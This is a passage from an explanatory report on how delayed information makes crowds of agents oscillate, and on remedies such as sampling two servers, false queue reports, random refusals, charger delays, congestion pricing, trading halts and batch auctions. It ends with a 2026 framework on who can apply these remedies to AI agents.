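With reports 5 seconds apart, the least busy server can finish five jobs between reports. Under the usual rule, it receives 45 jobs in that time and ends with about 40 waiting. With two random choices, it receives nine, because it is one of the two choices for only 20% of jobs, and it ends with about four waiting.

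Mitzenmacher simulated 100 servers running at 90% of capacity. Jobs that choose a server at random spend an average of 10 units of time in the system, where one unit is the average time needed to serve a job. When each job instead picked two servers at random and joined the one with the shorter reported queue, the average was 3.2 units with reports 1 unit old, 4.9 with reports 5 units old and 6.7 with reports 10 units old. Joining the shortest reported queue among all the servers was best when reports were current, but as the reports aged it soon became worse than choosing at random.

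Two choices also stop helping when the reports are too old. In the table's last column, the least busy server receives 90 jobs in the time it takes to finish 50. Dahlin notes that for one workload Mitzenmacher studied, two choices beat random choice only when reports came less than 36 units apart. At 100 units, random choice was twice as good.

Dahlin's own rule, in the table's last row, uses the report's age and the rate at which jobs arrive to send out jobs in proportions that should make the queues equal by the next report. With fresh reports it strongly favours short queues, and with very old ones it spreads jobs almost evenly. In simulations with moderately old reports, it beat existing methods by up to 60%. But it can perform poorly if programs' estimates of the arrival rate or the report's age are wrong.

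Varying the age of the information also helps. In Mitzenmacher's simulations, even the shortest-queue rule worked well when the age varied randomly from job to job, as the delay model would predict. Another solution is to add each new job to the published queue length as soon as it is assigned, without waiting for the server's next report. Engineers used essentially this method to stop rapid swings in queue lengths in TranSend, a real system. The method requires all jobs to pass through a shared record.

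Sampling two servers can fail if the servers differ in capacity. Suppose one of the ten servers has half the total capacity. A random pair includes it 20% of the time, so the other nine receive at least 80% of the jobs with half the capacity. If demand is 90% of total capacity, their queues grow without limit. Vargaftik, Keslassy and Orda, in *LSQ*, likewise warn that such sampling can be unstable or perform poorly in mixed systems. Late reports are still a practical problem, and *Balanced allocation* (2026) simulates them because large production services can't know every queue's exact length.

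A selfish program could read the whole report and join the shortest queue while the others sample two. Mitzenmacher tested this with different shares of evaders:

| Age of reports | Evaders | Evaders' average time | Others' average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1% | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 10% | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 1% | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 25% | 10.9 | 8.2 |

Evasion helps the evader when reports are fresh or few agents evade, but it is self-limiting when reports are old. Some evaders had less variable times even when their average time was worse, so a program with a deadline might still have reason to evade.

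### False reports and refused requests

An operator can also make the reports less reliable. *Handling emergent resource use oscillations* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2005) found that false queue reports reduced oscillation and improved performance over a wide range of conditions. *Efficiency through disinformation* (Metzler, Klein and Bar-Yam) analyzes a simple version with two equal servers.

Each server finishes one job per unit of time, so two clients become free and choose again. If both join the queue reported as shorter, that queue grows by one job and the other shrinks by one. The difference between the queues therefore changes by 2 per unit of time, and it keeps moving in the same direction until the clients learn that the other queue has become shorter. With a delay of τ, the difference swings between +2τ and −2τ, and a full cycle takes 4τ. If the delay is 5, one queue is at times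 10 jobs longer than the other.

Now suppose each client independently has a probability p of being told that the longer queue is the shorter one. The clients who choose wrongly offset some of those who choose correctly, so the swing shrinks to 2τ(1 − 2p). If a quarter of the reports are false, the swing halves. The errors must be independent, because a single false broadcast would send every client to the longer queue.

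The method is worth using only when the swings are large. Without it, the servers lose no capacity unless a queue empties, which happens when 2τ exceeds the number of clients. With 100 clients and a delay of 100, the two servers together finish 1.5 jobs per unit of time instead of 2. When the swings involve only a few jobs, the randomness it adds can do more harm than the oscillation.

False reports also make it harder for clients to respond to real differences. If one server has 75% of the total capacity, it needs 75% of the clients, so p has to stay below 25%. If 20% of clients always use the same server, the other clients can balance the load only while p is below 37.5%.

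A client who discovered the deception would not gain from a true report of the same age. In the regular swing that Metzler and colleagues describe, a true report that is one delay old identifies the shorter queue only half the time. Newer information would help, so clients have a reason to check the servers directly. Customers who catch the operator lying about queues may also doubt its other reports. Competing servers have no obvious reason to cooperate, because each gains customers by claiming to be less busy.

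Refusing requests at random has the same effect without any lies. If each server refuses a third of requests and each refused client tries the other one, a quarter of all clients end up at the server they did not want, as with p = 0.25. In their 2008 simulations, Klein and colleagues made refusals more likely at busier servers. With the longer delay, this cut the average task time from 167 units to 161 and raised average quality in the cinema-like version from 7.6 to 9.6, undoing nearly all the harm.

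These gains had a drawback, because the servers also refused requests when nothing was oscillating. They refused about a third of requests in the queueing version and about 60% in the other version, where clients also completed about 8% fewer requests. Klein and colleagues then had each server look for regular swings in its recent load and refuse requests only when it found them. In calm periods, refusals fell to zero in the queueing version and 6% in the other. The servers also compared their loads to avoid reacting to ordinary changes in demand, since a general rise in demand affects both servers, whereas in an oscillation one fills as the other empties. Such a switch needs careful tuning because a control that turns on and off too late can itself cause swings.

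The simulated clients accepted a refusal and moved on. A client could instead keep asking its preferred server until it got in. If all clients did this and the refusal rate was fixed, they would all end up at their preferred servers, and the refusals would only add traffic.

### Different messages and ranges for drivers

Road authorities can add uncertainty to what they tell drivers while keeping it accurate on average. Mareček, Shorten and Yu (2014), in *Signalling and obfuscation for congestion control*, simulated 40 drivers choosing between two roads. In one scheme, each driver receives the last measured cost of each road plus a separate random error. The errors are added to spread out the drivers' responses, as perception errors do in Huberman and Hogg's model.

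In their example, the best division puts 20% of drivers on road A, for an average cost of 1.21. If everyone receives exact costs, all 40 drivers switch back and forth between the roads, and the average cost is 1.88. With a random error of 0.6 in the difference between the two costs, the formulas give about 28% on road A and an average cost of roughly 1.25. With much smaller errors, the simulated drivers kept switching back and forth. Mareček and colleagues prove that the probabilities of different traffic levels settle over time, but the traffic itself may keep changing.

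Their second scheme sends everyone the same message, a range of possible travel times for each road. Suppose the first road's range is 10 to 40 minutes and the second's is 20 to 30. Cautious drivers compare the worst cases and choose the second road, while optimists compare the best cases and choose the first. The same message can therefore split drivers between the roads if they differ in their attitude to risk. If they all weigh the best and worst cases the same way, as copies of one AI model might, they all choose the same road.

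These ranges included a random element, which the public might not accept. *r-Extreme Signalling for Congestion Control* (Mareček, Shorten and Yu, 2014) instead used the lowest and highest costs from the last few periods, which any driver could check. The researchers tested this on a standard model of Sioux Falls with 360,600 drivers and 76 road segments. Ranges led to lower total costs than single figures when they capped the travel time on overloaded roads. Without the cap, the results were mixed, and a range covering only two periods seemed to work best.

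The simulated drivers came in five types, from fully cautious to fully optimistic, and the share of each type varied at random from one period to the next. Mareček and colleagues leave open how real people respond to ranges, and the whole scheme depends on the answer. The general idea of dividing the audience has at least some support, since the AI agents that Ezaki and colleagues used as drivers had shorter trips when only some of them received a warning.

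### Random delays for car chargers

The UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require home chargers in Britain to wait, by default, for a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second, before starting to charge or changing their charging rate. Chargers must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable remotely.

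The delay does not apply if the owner or another user overrides it, if an equivalent random delay has already been applied, or if the charger is providing certain services to the grid under remote control, which may need an immediate response. A charger must not let anyone override the delay if doing so could endanger people.

The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Complying with the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2022) explains that the rules cover most new home and workplace chargers sold in Great Britain after 30 June 2022. They exclude public chargers and those of 50 kilowatts or more. The UK government has since drafted rules that would require random delays in other smart appliances. Its consultation on the *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* closed in February 2026. At the time, the government expected to put the rules before Parliament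 in the second quarter of 2026.

When the thousand cars in the earlier example all start charging at midnight, demand jumps by 7 megawatts at once. With the default delay, it rises by about 0.7 megawatts a minute for ten minutes, which gives the grid time to adjust. But each car needs two hours, so all thousand are still charging together from 12:10 to 2:00 and the peak remains 7 megawatts. Even a 30-minute delay would not lower it. Spreading the starting times evenly over four hours would halve the peak, but owners would have to wait much longer or a central system would have to schedule the charging. The British rule protects the grid from sudden changes, but it does little for an overloaded local transformer.

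An owner who cancels the delay gains only five minutes on average, and most cars stay plugged in all night anyway, so the rule can let people opt out with little risk that everyone will.

### Prices that respond to congestion

A *congestion price* charges users for the delay they cause others. On Pigou's roads, a toll on the variable road worth half a unit of delay splits drivers evenly between the two roads. Drivers on the fixed road have a delay of 1, while those on the variable road have a delay of ½ and pay a toll of ½. The average delay falls from 1 to ¾, but each driver's delay and toll still add up to 1, so drivers benefit only if the toll revenue is spent on them.

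A fixed toll can correct a wasteful equilibrium without causing swings. Prices based on recent demand are riskier, though they can work. Suppose 1,000 electric cars each charge in one of two half-hours. At equal prices, 600 owners choose the first, and each penny added to its price moves 50 cars to the second. Every day, the electricity company raises the first half-hour's price by a penny for every 50 cars above 500, or lowers it by a penny for every 50 below. On the first day, 600 cars use the first half-hour, so the company adds 2 pence, and the next day the cars divide evenly.

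If the company's figures are one day older, the number of cars in the first half-hour never settles under the same rule. The company again sees 600 cars and adds 2 pence, but it repeats the increase the next day because its figures don't yet include the effect of the first one. The number of cars runs 600, 600, 500, 400, 400, 500, and then the sequence repeats. If the company halves its price changes, the number does settle, and it is within about 13 cars of 500 by the seventh day.

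Even with up-to-date figures, the company can cause swings by misjudging how strongly customers respond to price. If it believes that a penny moves only 20 cars, it first adds 5 pence. The number of cars then goes from 600 to 350, 725 and 163, with each error 50% larger than the last. This could easily happen when people replace manual timers with programs that look for the lowest price, because the programs respond far more strongly to each penny.

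The blockchain Ethereum uses an automatic price of this kind. Its base fee rises or falls by up to 12.5% with each new block of transactions, depending on how full the previous block was. In 2021 Stefanos Leonardos, Georgios Piliouras and colleagues proved that such a rule settles if its steps are small enough, but can become chaotic if they are larger. Even in the chaotic case, the average block size can be close to its target, so the instability again may not show up in the average.

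Users may also treat a price as information. Michael Janson and David Levinson found that more drivers used Minnesota's toll lanes when the displayed toll went up, apparently because they took a high toll as a sign of congestion in the free lanes. Raising the price to clear a crowded toll lane could therefore attract more cars to it.

### Trading halts and batch auctions

Stock exchanges can stop trading after a sharp fall, which gives buyers time to return. In the flash crash of 2010, prices steadied after a five-second pause in futures trading. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and they did so four times in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that these halts had calmed the market without causing harm. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because nobody can observe the same days without a halt,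 and the exchanges were partly judging their own rule.

The main worry about halts is the *magnet effect*, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so trigger it. Suppose selling now costs a trader 1% more than waiting until the afternoon, but being unable to sell that day would cost 3%. The trader should sell now if the chance of a halt is above one third. Each early sale lowers the price and makes a halt more likely, which gives other traders more reason to sell, so a small fall in price can set off a rush.

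China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. Its new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, prices reached the second limit within minutes of the pause. On 7 January, the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rule after four days of trading. The two limits were so close that anyone who still held shares after the pause had reason to fear being locked in. In the US, the limit after 7% is 13%. But investors in China were also reacting to bad economic news, so the episode does not show how far prices would have fallen without the rule.

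Halts in individual securities can also weaken the link between prices that would have brought buyers back. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with the prices of the shares it holds, but they find this hard when trading in either is halted.

In a *batch auction*, the exchange collects orders for a short time and then fills them all at one price. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015 that stock exchanges hold such auctions as often as every tenth of a second. A trader who is a millionth of a second faster would then gain almost nothing from that speed.

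Traders in an auction act together, as the programs did in the stampede between two servers. But the exchange combines all the orders before anyone trades, whereas the programs learned about the crowd only after joining it. If there are too many sellers, the price falls until some sell orders no longer qualify or new buy orders do.

Batch auctions would probably help most with price spikes that last less than a second, when a single large order uses up the few available offers. They would do much less against a slow crash. The large sale in the 2010 crash had been running for about 13 minutes before the pause, long enough for 7,800 auctions at one every tenth of a second. The Taiwan Stock Exchange used batch auctions until March 2020, which shows that a large market can operate with them, but not that they prevent crashes. Traders who dislike the delay can also move to another exchange if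 one is available.

### Who can apply each remedy

The 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues sorts deployments of AI agents by how much common governance they have, because this determines which controls are possible. In *singular governance*, one organisation controls all the agents. In *federated governance*, several organisations accept shared rules. In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and failures can appear across a whole population. As control becomes more dispersed, the framework relies more on shared rules, public infrastructure and collective action.

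Destabilising dynamics, as Reid and colleagues call them, arise from many agents acting independently, so the available remedies depend on who controls those agents. A company can make each of its own agents sample two servers. A marketplace can write random delays into its terms of use. On the open internet, an organisation can restrict its own agents but cannot make strangers' agents cooperate. A server can still refuse requests or charge for them, because neither requires the agents' consent.

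The framework helps identify who can act, but evidence that a control works has to come from elsewhere. Tolls, trading halts and random charging delays are in use, while false queue reports and cost ranges have been studied mainly in simulations. Few of these remedies have been tested on agents built on language models. Reid and colleagues also identify gaps in methods for evaluating groups of agents and in standards for agent identity. Identity matters because a user could get around a limit of ten requests per agent by starting a hundred agents.

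The remedies also differ in what they cost when nothing is wrong and in how much an agent gains by evading them:

| Remedy | Who has to act | Cost in calm periods | Gain from evading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random servers | Whoever assigns the jobs | Longer waits if reports are current | Shorter waits if reports are fresh or evaders few |
| False reports | Whoever publishes the reports | Some clients join the longer queue | None without newer information |
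| Random refusals | The servers | Repeated requests, unless refusals stop in calm periods | The preferred server, by asking repeatedly |
| Cost ranges | The road authority | Less precise information | A better route, if exact and current times are available |
| Random charging delay | Charger makers and sellers | About five minutes per charge | About five minutes |
| Congestion price | An operator able to charge | Cost of collection, and any toll still in force | The whole toll |
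| Trading halt | The exchanges | Almost none | A sale before the halt |
| Batch auction | The exchanges | A fraction of a second per trade | Faster trading elsewhere |

A remedy is easiest to maintain when agents gain little by evading it, as with the charging delay. Tolls need enforcement because a driver who evades one saves the full amount. Trading halts are unusual because trying to escape one can trigger it. Users may get around false reports and cost ranges by finding a better source of information, which is easier for an AI agent that can check every server or road in seconds than for a person. If many agents switch to the same new source, they may start to move together again, in response to reports that the operator does not control.
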